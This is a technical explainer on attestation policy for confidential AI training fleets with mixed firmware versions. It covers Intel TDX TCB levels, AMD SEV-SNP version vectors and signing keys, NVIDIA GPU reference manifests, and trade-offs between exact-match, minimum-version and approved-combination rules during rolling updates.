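# Mixed firmware versions and rolling updates in attested AI training fleets

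## What attestation checks, and why a training fleet runs mixed versions

Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another which firmware and software it is running. Firmware is the low-level code that a chip or circuit board runs beneath the operating system. The computer sends a signed description of its state, and a separate service compares that description with known-good states. In AI training, a server, or node, can be required to pass this check before it receives the keys to the model weights and the training data. The requirement is meant to stop a dishonest operator or an intruder from bringing in a tampered machine and reading the secrets out of its memory.

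A large training run occupies thousands of nodes for weeks. Each node has about ten separately updated pieces of code from several companies, which publish security fixes on their own schedules. Eventually, nodes in the same job run different versions of the same component, which is called version skew. An attestation policy that accepts only one exact configuration then excludes part of the fleet, but accepting anything roughly recent admits machines with known flaws.

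### Roles and terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical specifications for the internet. Its RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), describes roles and messages that fit any processor maker's hardware. The RFC is informational, not a standard.

The machine being checked is the attester. It produces evidence, a set of claims about itself such as version numbers, settings and measurements. A measurement is usually a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the measured code changes. A service called the verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the known-good measurements or version numbers that typically come from the manufacturer. It then applies an appraisal policy, the rules for turning the comparison into a verdict, which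 is called the attestation result. The relying party, the service that has something to protect, uses this result to decide what the machine may do.

Under RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, an attestation result can be a simple yes or no, or it can list facts about the machine. The relying party applies its own appraisal policy to the result. A verifier can therefore report that a node is genuine but one firmware release behind, and a key service can decide whether to accept it. Other documents use the term "golden measurements" for reference values and assume a test for equality, but under RFC 9334 a policy may also test against a range or a set of approved values.

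The protection comes from a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks access to it from the host (the operating system and virtualisation software that run the physical server). Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The software running inside the virtual machine is called the guest.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that the protection depends on. It deliberately excludes the host operating system. *Infrastructure Setup*, Intel's guide for companies that host TDX machines, lists among the TCB components the processor's microcode, several Intel start-up modules, and the TDX module, which is the Intel code that manages confidential virtual machines. Intel defines the TCB level as the combination of all these components' patch versions, so one outdated component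 changes the level of the whole machine.

Many components also carry a security version number (SVN), a counter that the maker raises when a release fixes a security flaw. The hardware can use it to block a return to the flawed release. A release that only fixes a crash doesn't change the SVN, so two nodes can run different builds with the same SVN, and a policy that checks only SVNs won't distinguish them.

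Attestation guards the release of decryption keys. The operator stores weights and data encrypted, and a key service gives a node the key only after the verifier accepts the node's evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same arrangement for a manufacturer that ships devices containing a machine-learning model and wants to keep the model secret, possibly from its own customers.

### One node from power-on to key

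An AI training server might have Intel processors and several NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in training. When the server powers on, its management controller, a small separate computer that operators use to control the server remotely, brings up the main board. The BIOS, the server's start-up firmware, loads microcode into the processors and runs Intel's start-up modules. On a first boot, the BIOS also prepares a manifest of the installed processors, which the operator sends to Intel to register the server. Intel then issues the certificate needed to trace the server's evidence back to a genuine Intel chip.

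The host then starts a confidential virtual machine and passes the GPUs through to it. This doesn't require trusting the host, because TDX measures what the host loads into the virtual machine, and altered code would produce a different measurement.

Inside the guest, NVIDIA's driver brings up the GPUs. NVIDIA keeps most of the GPU's firmware closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this stage for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the calls between the driver and the GPU. The driver supplies the firmware for the GPU's control processor, called the GPU System Processor (GSP). Another processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on that firmware before launching it. The driver and the GPU also agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt traffic between them.

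A verifier program in the guest next asks the GPU for an attestation report. According to Gu and colleagues, the program first checks a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It then reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's own start-up firmware) from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions. The report holds 64 measurement records, and if the program finds a mismatch with the reference values, it concludes that the GPU is not in an expected state. If everything matches, the guest can switch the GPU to its ready state. The driver accepts no work until then, according to NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for its Trusted Computing Solutions.

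The guest still has to prove its own state. It requests a report from the TDX hardware that includes a random number the verifier has just sent and a public key the guest has just generated. A small protected program on the same host confirms that the report originated there and signs it, producing what Intel calls a quote. The verifier checks the signature, the TCB level, the guest's measurements, the random number, and the public key. These checks require verification collateral, which is vendor-signed data such as the list of current TCB levels. Intel currently sets each download of this data to expire after 30 days. If the key service accepts the result, it encrypts the decryption key to the guest's public key and sends it. The node can then read its share of the weights and join the job.

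The remote verifier can examine the GPUs' evidence itself, or it can rely on the check inside the guest if the quote covers the program that performed it. Both approaches fit RFC 9334, which defines a machine built from separately attesting parts as a composite device and allows its lead part to act as verifier for the others.

This sequence covers only a single moment. The random number shows that the guest signed its claims after the verifier asked for them, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the claims may rest on values measured long before, for example at boot, and that the machine or the policy may change immediately afterwards. Policy changes are the difficult case on a run of several weeks, because when a vendor publishes a fix and the list of current versions changes, a node that nobody has touched becomes out of date.

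### The parts that carry versions

The code in a node arrives by several routes. Who can update each part depends on who makes it and which side loads its code.

| Part | Who ships it | Where it loads from |
|---|---|---|
| CPU microcode | Intel or AMD, often inside the server maker's BIOS image | Host side, early in the boot |
| BIOS and the start-up modules it carries | Server maker, with modules from the CPU maker | Host side, from flash memory on the main board |
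| TDX module | Intel | Host side |
| SEV-SNP firmware | AMD | Host side, onto a security processor in the CPU |
| Management controller firmware | Server maker | The controller's own flash memory |
| GPU VBIOS | NVIDIA, in a firmware bundle for the GPU board | The GPU's flash memory, which the host side can rewrite |
| GPU driver and GSP firmware | NVIDIA | Guest |
| Firmware of the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs | NVIDIA, with the GPU board | Host side |
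| Network card firmware | Card maker or server maker | The card's flash memory, which the host side can rewrite |
| Guest kernel and system image | Owner of the workload, or the cloud provider | Guest |

The Intel and GPU rows draw on Intel and NVIDIA documents and on experiments by Gu and colleagues. The rows on AMD's firmware, the management controller and the network card follow general server practice.

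In a rented cluster, the cloud provider controls the host and the customer controls the guest. A customer can move to a new GPU driver by restarting virtual machines, but a VBIOS update has to wait for the provider's maintenance window. Driver and VBIOS versions can therefore change separately. Gu and colleagues' test server ran VBIOS version 96.00.61.00.01 beneath two confidential virtual machines, one with driver 550.54.15 and the other with 570.86.15. Both drivers worked for their experiments. But for the 580 series of drivers, NVIDIA gives 96.00.D9.00 as the minimum VBIOS for confidential mode on an H100. The VBIOS version numbers are hexadecimal, so the test server is below that minimum, and the server's owner would have to flash the GPUs from the host side before using a 580 driver in confidential mode.

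### Synchronous training and checkpoints

Training a large model is usually synchronous. Each node works on its own share of the data or slice of the model, and at every step the nodes exchange results and update the weights before any of them continues. A step takes as long as the slowest node, and if one node drops out, the rest wait. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the position in the data. After a failure, the operator replaces the node, reloads the last checkpoint on every node and repeats the steps that followed it. With hourly checkpoints, a failure at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, or 1,000 node-hours across 2,000 nodes, not counting the restart. The replacement node must pass attestation to get the key it needs to read the checkpoint. If the verifier rejects it and no spare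 is ready, the other 1,999 nodes sit idle.

Planned restarts raise the same problem. According to NVIDIA's notes, the encryption keys between the CPU side and the GPUs cannot rotate in one mode for servers with eight Hopper-generation GPUs (the H100 and its relatives). Getting new keys requires shutting down the confidential virtual machine and launching it again, and an application that runs out of the one-time values used in the encryption will crash. A node that restarts for this reason is checked at the gate again, under the current policy instead of the one that first admitted it.

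### How versions drift apart

Most causes of version skew are part of ordinary data-centre work. The description below is based on that general practice, except where a vendor document covers the point.

Operators rarely update every server at once, because a bad release would then hit all of them. They begin with a few, watch for problems, and widen the rollout over days or weeks. For example, according to NVIDIA's notes, version 1.6.0 of the firmware bundle for Hopper boards raised the risk that a GPU or an NVSwitch would disappear from the server's internal bus during a power cycle, and a reboot was needed to bring it back. NVIDIA fixed the fault in 1.7.0 and recommends 1.8.0 or later. A careful operator would have had only part of the fleet on 1.6.0 when the fault came to light, with the rest on an older version.

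Repairs can reintroduce older firmware, because a replacement main board or GPU arrives with whatever version the factory installed, perhaps months earlier. On Intel servers, replacing a CPU also requires a new registration with Intel, so the repaired node may lack a usable certificate even when its firmware is right.

A fleet bought from several server makers receives fixes on different dates. Intel can publish a microcode fix for everyone on one day, but when the fix ships inside a BIOS image, each maker has to build, test and release its own image.

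A fleet with several hardware generations cannot require a single firmware version. NVIDIA's minimum VBIOS for confidential mode is 96.00.D9.00 on the H100 and H200, 96.00.5E.00 on the H800 (a variant of the same generation) and 97.00.C5.00 on the newer B200. The B200 also needs a later version of NVIDIA's verifier software, 2.6.0 rather than 2.5.0. The requirements also change over time. NVIDIA issued the notes twice in August 2025, and the second edition changed the VBIOS version for the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

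Updates also fail, sometimes partway through. A fix delivered through the BIOS takes effect only after a reboot. According to Intel's guide, the operator also has to register the server again and fetch new certificates before the server can produce quotes at the new TCB level. Until it has those certificates, a node with the new firmware cannot prove that it is patched.

In a large fleet, even a small chance that each node is behind can make full uniformity unlikely. If each of 2,000 nodes independently has a 0.999 probability of being current, the chance that all of them are current is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5%. On average, two nodes are behind. For a 95% chance of a fully uniform fleet, each node's chance of being behind would have to be about 1 in 39,000.

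Real lapses are not independent, because a late BIOS from one maker or a faulty batch of boards affects many nodes together. This clustering raises the chance of a perfectly uniform fleet above 13.5% on a quiet day, but it also means that a bad day can leave hundreds of nodes behind instead of two. The figure of 0.999 does not apply during a staged rollout, because the share of current nodes rises gradually as the update spreads.

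Rollouts are also frequent compared with the length of a run. Intel aims for two TCB recoveries a year, in which it releases fixes and raises the TCB level that attestation enforces. If these were evenly spaced, a 90-day run would have about a 50% chance of meeting one, not counting releases from GPU, switch and server makers.

### How much is public about confidential training

The public evidence is fairly good on single servers and thin beyond them. The most direct measurement of training comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing. They ran each test twice on one host with eight B200 GPUs, once with confidential mode on and once with it off. Confidential mode slowed training of two in-house models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters across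 all eight GPUs by 10 to 13%, which they attribute entirely to the encryption of traffic between the GPUs. They did not measure attestation or the start-up time of confidential virtual machines, both of which add time whenever a node restarts. The tests took several weeks and spanned several versions of the serving software, so they call comparisons between their configurations only "directional".

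NVIDIA's August 2025 notes limited confidential mode on the B200 to one GPU per virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues could attach only one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on their server. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were training across eight GPUs. NVIDIA's overview page for its attestation services lists secure AI training as a use but describes no deployment.

None of these works covers jobs that run on more than one server, and connecting servers is a hard part. Large clusters commonly use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's 2025 notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid consider transfers between nodes structurally harder under encryption and left them out of their measurements.

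## Exact matches, minimum versions and approved combinations

A verifier checking a fleet with mixed firmware versions needs a rule for which versions to accept. The rule can require the measured hash of the code to equal a stored one, set a minimum SVN for each component, or list approved combinations of versions. Vendor specifications and IETF drafts document these rules in detail, and a public bug report shows version numbers from a real server. Operators of large training fleets have published little about the rules they apply.

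### Exact measurements

An exact match gives the strongest proof of which software a node loaded. If the hash of the node's guest image equals the stored value, the node loaded that exact image. The match doesn't prove that the image is safe, because a flawed build keeps the same hash after researchers find the flaw. The build continues to pass until someone deletes its hash from the verifier's list.

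Hashes also have no order. When a node presents an unknown hash, the verifier cannot determine whether the code is one release newer, five years old or an attacker's, so it has to reject the node. In a mixed fleet, the operator must therefore add each release's hash before the first node takes the update, even when the release only fixes a crash, and keep the old hash until the last node has updated.

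Nodes that run identical software can fail too. On AMD servers, the launch measurement covers the starting values of the registers in each virtual CPU, and different hypervisors (the host programs that run virtual machines) choose different values. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) compares three hypervisors. QEMU, which is open source, sets one register to the processor's family, model and stepping numbers. Google's Compute Engine always sets that register to 0x600, and Amazon's EC2 sets it to zero. The same guest image therefore gives different measurements on different clouds and, under QEMU, on different processor generations in the same building. The measurement also changes with the number of virtual CPUs, because the hypervisor adds a measured record for each.

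Glaze, who works at Google, proposes that the hypervisor provide an ordered log of everything it loaded. The verifier can recompute the overall hash from the log and then check each entry separately, so it can recognize the expected kernel even when register values differ.

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how the owner of a guest can sign an identity block that holds the expected launch measurement. The firmware checks the block before the guest runs, and the attestation report then includes a fingerprint of the owner's key. The block can also give the guest image its own SVN. A verifier can use the fingerprint and the SVN to accept any image that the owner signed with an SVN of, say, 7 or more. The verifier then doesn't need a growing list of hashes, but anyone who steals the key can get any image admitted.

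### Minimum security versions

A component that meets a minimum SVN contains every security fix up to that number, provided that the vendor raised the counter correctly. During a rollout, nodes on the old and new releases both pass as long as the old one still meets the minimum. The operator doesn't have to change the policy for releases that fix only crashes.

A minimum-version policy does not specify exactly which builds the verifier will admit. A policy written in March accepts a release that the vendor publishes in June, before the operator has run a training step on it. A minimum also cannot exclude one bad release in the middle of a series. For example, any minimum that accepts the release before NVIDIA's faulty 1.6.0 bundle for Hopper boards also accepts the faulty bundle.

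An IETF draft on endorsements lists ways of matching that close these gaps. A policy can require that a value belong to an allowed set, stay out of a disallowed set, or fall between a minimum and a maximum. A disallowed set excludes the bad release. A maximum blocks untested releases, but it also blocks emergency patches. If the operator sets it in March and a vendor ships an urgent fix in April, the verifier rejects the first nodes to install the fix.

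### Version vectors are only partly ordered

Any two versions of a single component can be ranked, but two combinations of versions across several components often cannot. AMD describes the state of a server with a vector of security version numbers (SVNs) called the TCB_VERSION. On the Milan and Genoa generations of its server processors, the four fields are microcode, SNP firmware, TEE (the operating system of the security processor inside the CPU) and boot loader (the code that starts that security processor). The microcode field gives the lowest patch level of any core, so one core with older microcode lowers the value for the whole machine.

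One vector is at least as new as another if every field is equal or higher. If each vector is ahead in some field, neither is newer, and the two are incomparable. For example, node A at (213, 23, 0, 4) has newer microcode than node B at (211, 24, 0, 4), but node B has newer SNP firmware, so neither node has every fix that the other has.

Ordinary maintenance can produce this pair. The Red Hat bug report *The TCB versions did NOT match on Milan* includes the start-up log of a Milan server. During boot, Linux raised the server's microcode from 211 to 213 and replaced SNP firmware build 1.55.17 with 1.55.29, which carries SVN 24. The server would have looked like node A if only the microcode update had worked, and like node B if only the firmware update had worked.

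The table shows the results of applying different rules to these two nodes and to node C, a server at (211, 23, 0, 4) that received neither update.

| Rule | Node A (213, 23, 0, 4) | Node B (211, 24, 0, 4) | Node C (211, 23, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with (213, 23, 0, 4) | Admits | Rejects | Rejects |
| Minimum (213, 24, 0, 4) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Minimum (213, 23, 0, 4) | Admits | Rejects | Rejects |
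| Minimum (211, 24, 0, 4) | Rejects | Admits | Rejects |
| Minimum (211, 23, 0, 4) | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| Approved list with A's and B's vectors | Admits | Admits | Rejects |
| Whole vector as one number, at least B's | Admits | Admits | Rejects |

Per-component minimums that admit both A and B can be no higher than 211 for microcode and 23 for SNP firmware, so they also admit node C, which is behind on both. An operator who wants to admit A and B but not C needs a list of approved combinations. Whether to admit A and B at all depends on which is worse, the flaw in the old microcode or the flaw in the old firmware, and version numbers don't show that.

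The method in the last row can accept older firmware, even though its results look the same as those of the approved list. AMD packs the vector into a single 64-bit number with microcode in the highest byte. In hexadecimal, node A is D517000000000004 and node B is D318000000000004. A verifier that compares these as ordinary numbers ranks A above B despite A's older firmware. It would also admit a server with microcode 212 and SNP firmware 0, because the higher microcode byte outweighs all the bytes after it. Glaze warns that this kind of ordering makes downgrade attacks possible, and the draft requires whoever supplies reference values to state an overall minimum for the combination. But the draft still encodes the vector as a single SVN and applies a general SVN comparison to it, so verifier developers have to take care to split the number into its fields.

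The layout also depends on the processor. On the newer Turin generation, AMD adds a fifth field and moves three of the others. A verifier that applied the Milan layout to a Turin report would look for the SNP firmware version in reserved bits and mistake the boot loader's SVN for the TEE's. A fleet with both generations needs a separate set of minimums for each.

### How AMD ties the version to the signing key

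A verifier can trust a version number only if it can trust the firmware that reports it. According to documentation from enclaive, a confidential computing company, AMD's earlier memory-encryption products relied on a version number that the security processor reported about itself. Flawed firmware could in principle have reported the fixed release's version number.

SEV-SNP cryptographically ties the firmware version in an attestation report to the key that signs it. The firmware signs each report with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from secrets unique to the chip and a TCB_VERSION, so a different version gives a different key. The verifier obtains AMD's certificate for that chip at that version and checks the signature against it. A report that lists SNP firmware 24 must therefore be signed with the key for 24.

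AMD specifies that the key can be computed for any version up to the one now running, but not for later ones, which lets a guest recover secrets it protected under an earlier version. A chain of one-way hashes has this property, because hashing the secret for version 24 gives the secret for version 23, but nobody can reverse the hash to get from 23 to 24. If "up to" applies to each field separately, as the purpose of the key requires, nodes A and B cannot sign as each other, but both could sign as node C.

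An AMD host can run newer firmware and report an older version. A valid signature for version 23 therefore proves that the server runs 23 or later, and a rule that requires an exact match on the reported version in effect sets a minimum. AMD provides a setting for this so that a cloud provider can install firmware across its servers while its customers are still fetching certificates for the new keys.

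On the Red Hat server, for example, the platform version was (213, 24, 0, 4) but the reported version was (213, 23, 0, 4), and the diagnostic tool marked the difference as a failure. A likely cause is that AMD lets a host load new firmware provisionally and keeps the reported version at the old level until the host commits to the new one. Until then, a verifier that requires 24 rejects a server that is already running the fix.

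An AMD report contains four version vectors (current, committed, launch and reported), and a policy has to specify which one it checks. Only the reported vector determines the signing key. If a policy checks the current vector instead, the Red Hat server passes a minimum of 24, but the verifier has to trust the firmware to report that version correctly.

Even the platform version of that server fell short. The bug report quotes AMD's security bulletin, which calls for both SNP firmware 24 and microcode revision 0x0A0011DB on Milan. The last byte of the revision, DB, is the microcode SVN, which is 219 in decimal, but the server had 213. A policy that checked only the firmware would have treated the server as fixed even though its microcode was too old.

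AMD also lets the guest's owner set a minimum version at launch, which the firmware enforces for the guest's whole life. This minimum applies to the firmware's interface version, such as 1.55, not to the SVN. Builds 1.55.17 and 1.55.29 both satisfy a minimum of 1.55, so the setting would not have distinguished the Red Hat server's old firmware from its new one.

Versioned keys add work in a large fleet because every chip needs a new certificate each time its vector changes. If 2,000 nodes take a microcode update one week and a firmware update the next, the verifier needs 4,000 new certificates, counting one per node. Cloud providers can instead use the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which comes from a seed that AMD keeps for each provider. One certificate then covers all of a provider's servers at a given version, so the same two updates need two certificates. The per-machine work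 moves to the provider, which has to request key material from AMD for each chip and version and load it onto the server.

### How Intel matches a machine to a level

Intel also ties its signing keys to the version. Intel's guide to its appraisal software (2024) describes the key that certifies a node's quotes as unique to the processor, its hardware patch level and the SVN of the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE). The PCE is a protected process on the host that certifies the key that signs the quotes.

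For the comparison, Intel publishes a signed, sorted list of TCB levels for each type of processor. Each level is a row of minimum SVNs with a status attached, such as UpToDate or OutOfDate. Intel gives this procedure for TDX:

1. The verifier reads the processor type from the node's certificate and downloads the list for that type.
2. Beginning with the first level on the list, it compares 16 component SVNs in the certificate with the 16 in the level. Each must be equal or higher.
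3. It compares the SVN of the PCE in the same way.
4. It compares a second row of SVNs, for the TDX components, which comes from the quote itself.
5. If every comparison succeeds, the verifier takes the status of that level and stops looking. If any fails, it moves down to the next level and starts the comparisons again. A node that matches no level is unsupported.
6. For a TDX module of major version 1 or later, the verifier also finds a separate list for that major version and looks up the module's own SVN there.

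The sample list in Intel's documentation has two levels whose requirements differ only in the PCE's SVN. The upper level requires 11 and has the status UpToDate, while the lower requires 5 and has the status OutOfDate. Both also require an SVN of 2 for one of Intel's start-up modules. A node that meets this requirement is UpToDate if its PCE is at 13, OutOfDate at 10 and unsupported at 4. A node with an SVN of 1 on that module matches neither level, so the verifier treats it as unsupported even if most of its TCB is newer than the list requires.

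The TDX module has a separate check because some numbers should not be compared by size. A developer, UsamaS, asked on Intel's forum why an earlier version of the procedure required one entry to match exactly when the others only had to reach a minimum. An Intel employee replied that the entry is the module's major version. An equality check was enough while TDX 1.0 was the only module, but TDX 1.5 introduced a second major version, so Intel had to change the logic. Each major version has its own SVN counter, so a single minimum across both would be meaningless.

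Splitting the procedure in two also means the verifier must combine two statuses, one for the module and one for everything else, and this has caused problems. In another forum notice, Intel describes a workaround that adds missing advisory identifiers to the list for four processor generations, but says it improves the output of its verification library without fully correcting it.

Intel's method combines minimums with approved combinations. Intel chooses which rows go on the list, and a node matches a row if it meets or exceeds the row's value in every column. Suppose Intel's list contained AMD-style levels of (213, 24, 0, 4) and (211, 23, 0, 4). Nodes A, B and C would all fall short of the upper level but meet the lower one, so the verifier would report the same status for all three.

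The same happens with known flaws. Intel says each level can list the identifiers of the security advisories that affect it. Nodes A and B would each be assigned the advisories for the lower level, including those that their own updates had fixed. This errs on the side of rejection, so an operator loses the use of some nodes during a rollout in which half the fleet has one update and half has the other.

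An operator's policy then uses the resulting status and doesn't compare the vectors again. In Intel's appraisal software, the policy lists which statuses to accept. It can also list advisories to reject, which is the IETF's disallowed set expressed as flaws instead of versions. An operator worried about one flaw can accept OutOfDate nodes unless the advisory for that flaw is attached to the nodes' level.

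### Thirty-six combinations

Intel's list covers only Intel's parts, but a training node also has a server maker's BIOS and NVIDIA's GPU software. Suppose a fleet in the middle of a rollout contains three BIOS versions, two microcode versions, three GPU driver versions and two VBIOS versions. That allows 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. Suppose the operator has run its training software on five of them.

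If the operator sets each component's minimum to the oldest version in use, all 36 combinations pass, including the 31 that nobody tested. Raising the minimums to allow only the two newest BIOS versions and the two newest drivers still leaves 16. The operator can get down to one combination only by requiring the newest version of everything, which rejects every node that the rollout has not yet reached.

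Some untested combinations are harmless, but others are known to fail. For example, NVIDIA's 580 drivers need a newer VBIOS in confidential mode than the one on Gu and colleagues' test server, which ran the 550 and 570 drivers. If the fleet has all three drivers and both VBIOS versions, one of the six pairs of driver and VBIOS is unsupported, which rules out 6 of the 36 combinations. Per-component minimums cannot exclude only this pair, because the 580 driver and the older VBIOS are each acceptable in other pairs. The operator needs a rule in which the minimum VBIOS depends on the driver.

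There are at most 36 combinations. The BIOS image includes microcode, and Linux can load a newer version over it but not an older one, so a server with the newest BIOS may be unable to run the oldest microcode. If that rules out one of the six pairs of BIOS and microcode versions, 30 combinations remain.

An approved list admits only the five tested combinations. The verifier then guarantees that every node has a configuration known to work, which is what the operator cares about most during a run. But the list is hard to maintain. One new driver release adds 12 possible combinations (3 × 2 × 2), and none of them passes until someone tests it and adds it to the list. An entry also has to be removed when a vendor discloses a flaw in any of its components. If the operator forgets, the list keeps admitting a vulnerable configuration, just as a forgotten hash would. Anyone who can edit the list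 can admit a bad machine, so the list needs the same protection as the keys it guards.

A list of approved combinations stays manageable if every node updates in the same order. Going from the oldest versions to the newest takes six updates: two for the BIOS, one for the microcode, two for the driver and one for the VBIOS. A node that installs them one at a time passes through seven combinations, counting the first and the last. If each node follows its own order, the fleet can reach all 36. Seven is still more than the five in the example, so the operator would have to test two more or install some updates together in one restart.

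### CoRIM, a shared format for the rules

Vendors give verifiers reference values in different formats. Intel publishes its lists of levels through its own web service, and NVIDIA has its own manifests for GPUs. The IETF is working on a common format, the *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (CoRIM), which is meant to let manufacturers and other suppliers give verifiers the data they need to judge evidence (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026). It uses CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON. Each statement in a manifest links a description of some hardware or software to the values expected of it.

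The CoRIM draft by Birkholz and colleagues has separate comparison rules for digests, SVNs and version strings, so a manifest can express the forms of acceptance rule directly. A digest must match exactly, and an SVN entry can state a minimum. For an approved combination, the supplier writes a conditional endorsement. If all the listed values are present, the verifier adds a further claim, for example that the supplier has certified this configuration. A conditional endorsement series holds an ordered list of alternatives, and the verifier applies the first that matches, as it does with Intel's levels.

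A manifest supplies the values, but the operator's appraisal policy determines how they are used. A CPU maker's manifest will not normally cover pairings with NVIDIA's drivers, so the operator would have to write its own manifest for the five tested combinations.

Each attestation technology also needs a profile, a document that maps its fields onto CoRIM's. Glaze's profile for SEV-SNP expired in February 2025 with its introduction unwritten and a placeholder for its permanent identifier. The IETF's *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026), a profile for Arm's confidential computing platform, was still a draft in June 2026.

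The main specification is closer to completion. Version 09 of the draft by Birkholz and colleagues entered its working group's last call, the final round of comments within the group, in October 2025. Fioccola (2026) reviewed that version for the IETF's operations specialists in *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-corim-09* and found minor issues to resolve before publication. Version 12 is still in last call. The group intends the result to become a Proposed Standard, the first stage of the IETF's standards track, but it is not yet an RFC, so details may still change for operators who adopt the format now.

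## Reference values for GPUs, switches and network cards

NVIDIA publishes reference values for its parts of a node, so the operator doesn't have to work them out. When NVIDIA builds a driver or VBIOS release, it also generates a signed list, called a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), of the measurements to expect from a GPU running that release. It serves these files from a cloud service. The evidence here is mostly NVIDIA's own documentation, with some details from an IETF wiki page and developer forums.

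### What a GPU manifest contains

Drivers and VBIOS releases have separate manifests, each an XML file in a standard format for software identification tags. The sample in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* is for driver 590.16 on a Blackwell chip. It contains a numbered list of measurements, each with a SHA-384 hash and a flag marking it active or inactive, followed by NVIDIA's signature and certificates.

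The measurements cover the GPU's firmware, its hardware configuration and its state after boot. A GPU with the right firmware versions can therefore fail attestation because someone booted it in developer mode.

In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure*, a developer reported that GPU attestation still passed with a modified build of NVIDIA's kernel driver loaded. According to a reply, the driver manifest covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver's own code in the guest's kernel. Only the CPU's measurement of the guest can cover that code, so an operator who wants to enforce a driver fix also needs a rule for the guest image.

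### From a reported version to a result

Once the verifier has authenticated the GPU's signed report, it chooses the manifests from the versions listed there:

1. It turns the reported versions into file identifiers. Driver 535.104.05 on a Hopper chip gives NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05. VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.01 gives NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001, in which the middle numbers identify the board model.
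2. It downloads both files and checks their format, signatures and certificates. It also asks NVIDIA's certificate status service whether any certificate is revoked. The question includes a new random number, so nobody can replay an old answer.
3. It confirms that the version written in each file equals the version on the GPU.
4. It confirms that no measurement is active in both files, and then compares the active entries with the GPU's measurements.
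5. It returns a set of claims with the result of each check, an overall result, and the driver and VBIOS versions.

Reporting a false version does little to hide a compromised GPU. The verifier would fetch the manifest for the reported version, and the GPU's real measurements wouldn't match it wherever that release differs from the one installed.

### A match does not show that a release is recent

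The service keeps manifests for old releases, so a GPU that truthfully reports an old version gets the manifest for that version and matches it. The service's list, as recorded on the IETF wiki page in April 2025, still included driver 535.104.05, which is older than either driver on Gu and colleagues' test server.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims for each GPU in version 3.0 of the format, and none compares the installed release with the newest one. NVIDIA writes that the service gives verifiers "the latest trusted reference values", but this describes the collection of files, not the release on any particular GPU.

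The operator can enforce recency by adding its own version rule. The claims contain no security version number for the GPU, so the rule has to compare the driver and VBIOS versions, which arrive as text. Comparing them as text would rank driver 550.127.05 below the older 550.90.07, because the character 1 comes before 9. The policy therefore has to split each version into its fields and compare them as numbers, reading the VBIOS fields as hexadecimal.

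NVIDIA can also withdraw a release by revoking the certificate behind its manifest. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, anyone running a revoked driver or VBIOS has to install a different release that NVIDIA hasn't revoked. If the revoked certificate belongs to the GPU, the advice is to stop using the device and replace it. An operator therefore needs to know which certificate was revoked before sending a technician.

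The operator doesn't have to do any work to withdraw a reference value, but NVIDIA chooses the date. Suppose 1,200 of a fleet's 2,000 nodes use a VBIOS that NVIDIA revokes during a training run. The nodes keep training until a verifier next checks them. If the job crashes and every node has to attest again, all 1,200 fail attestation at once.

A genuine release can also fail verification if its manifest is missing. The forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported* describes an H200 with VBIOS 96.00.9D.00.02. The service had no manifest for that version, although it had one for 96.00.BC.00.02. NVIDIA's remote verification service returns different error codes for a missing manifest, a failed download and a revoked certificate. A policy should treat them differently, because it makes sense to retry after a failed download but not when the manifest is missing. Looking up the manifest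 before flashing the first node is safer still.

### Local copies and delayed withdrawals

A fleet with three driver versions and two VBIOS versions on one GPU model needs only five manifests, regardless of its size. Keeping local copies is easy and removes a dependency on NVIDIA's service during a mass restart. It also reduces what NVIDIA learns about the fleet. NVIDIA collects IP addresses and unique device identities through the service, and could in principle use them to infer the fleet's size and restart times.

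Storing certificate status is riskier than storing manifests, because a release's manifest rarely needs to change but NVIDIA can revoke its certificate on any day. If the stored status can be a day old, a withdrawn release can keep passing for a day. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a service that runs on the customer's premises and stores both manifests and certificate status. Verifying on site doesn't by itself remove the dependence on NVIDIA. For example, Intel's local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs still relies on NVIDIA's service for manifests and certificate status.

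### Certificates on hold

Revocation is normally permanent, but certificate standards also allow a hold, which the issuer can later lift or make permanent. If the revocation reason is CERT_HOLD, NVIDIA's verifier adds a warning to its claims. Operators can look up a release in advance in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential mode. The matrix has a column for manifest status, and CERTHOLD is one of the possible values.

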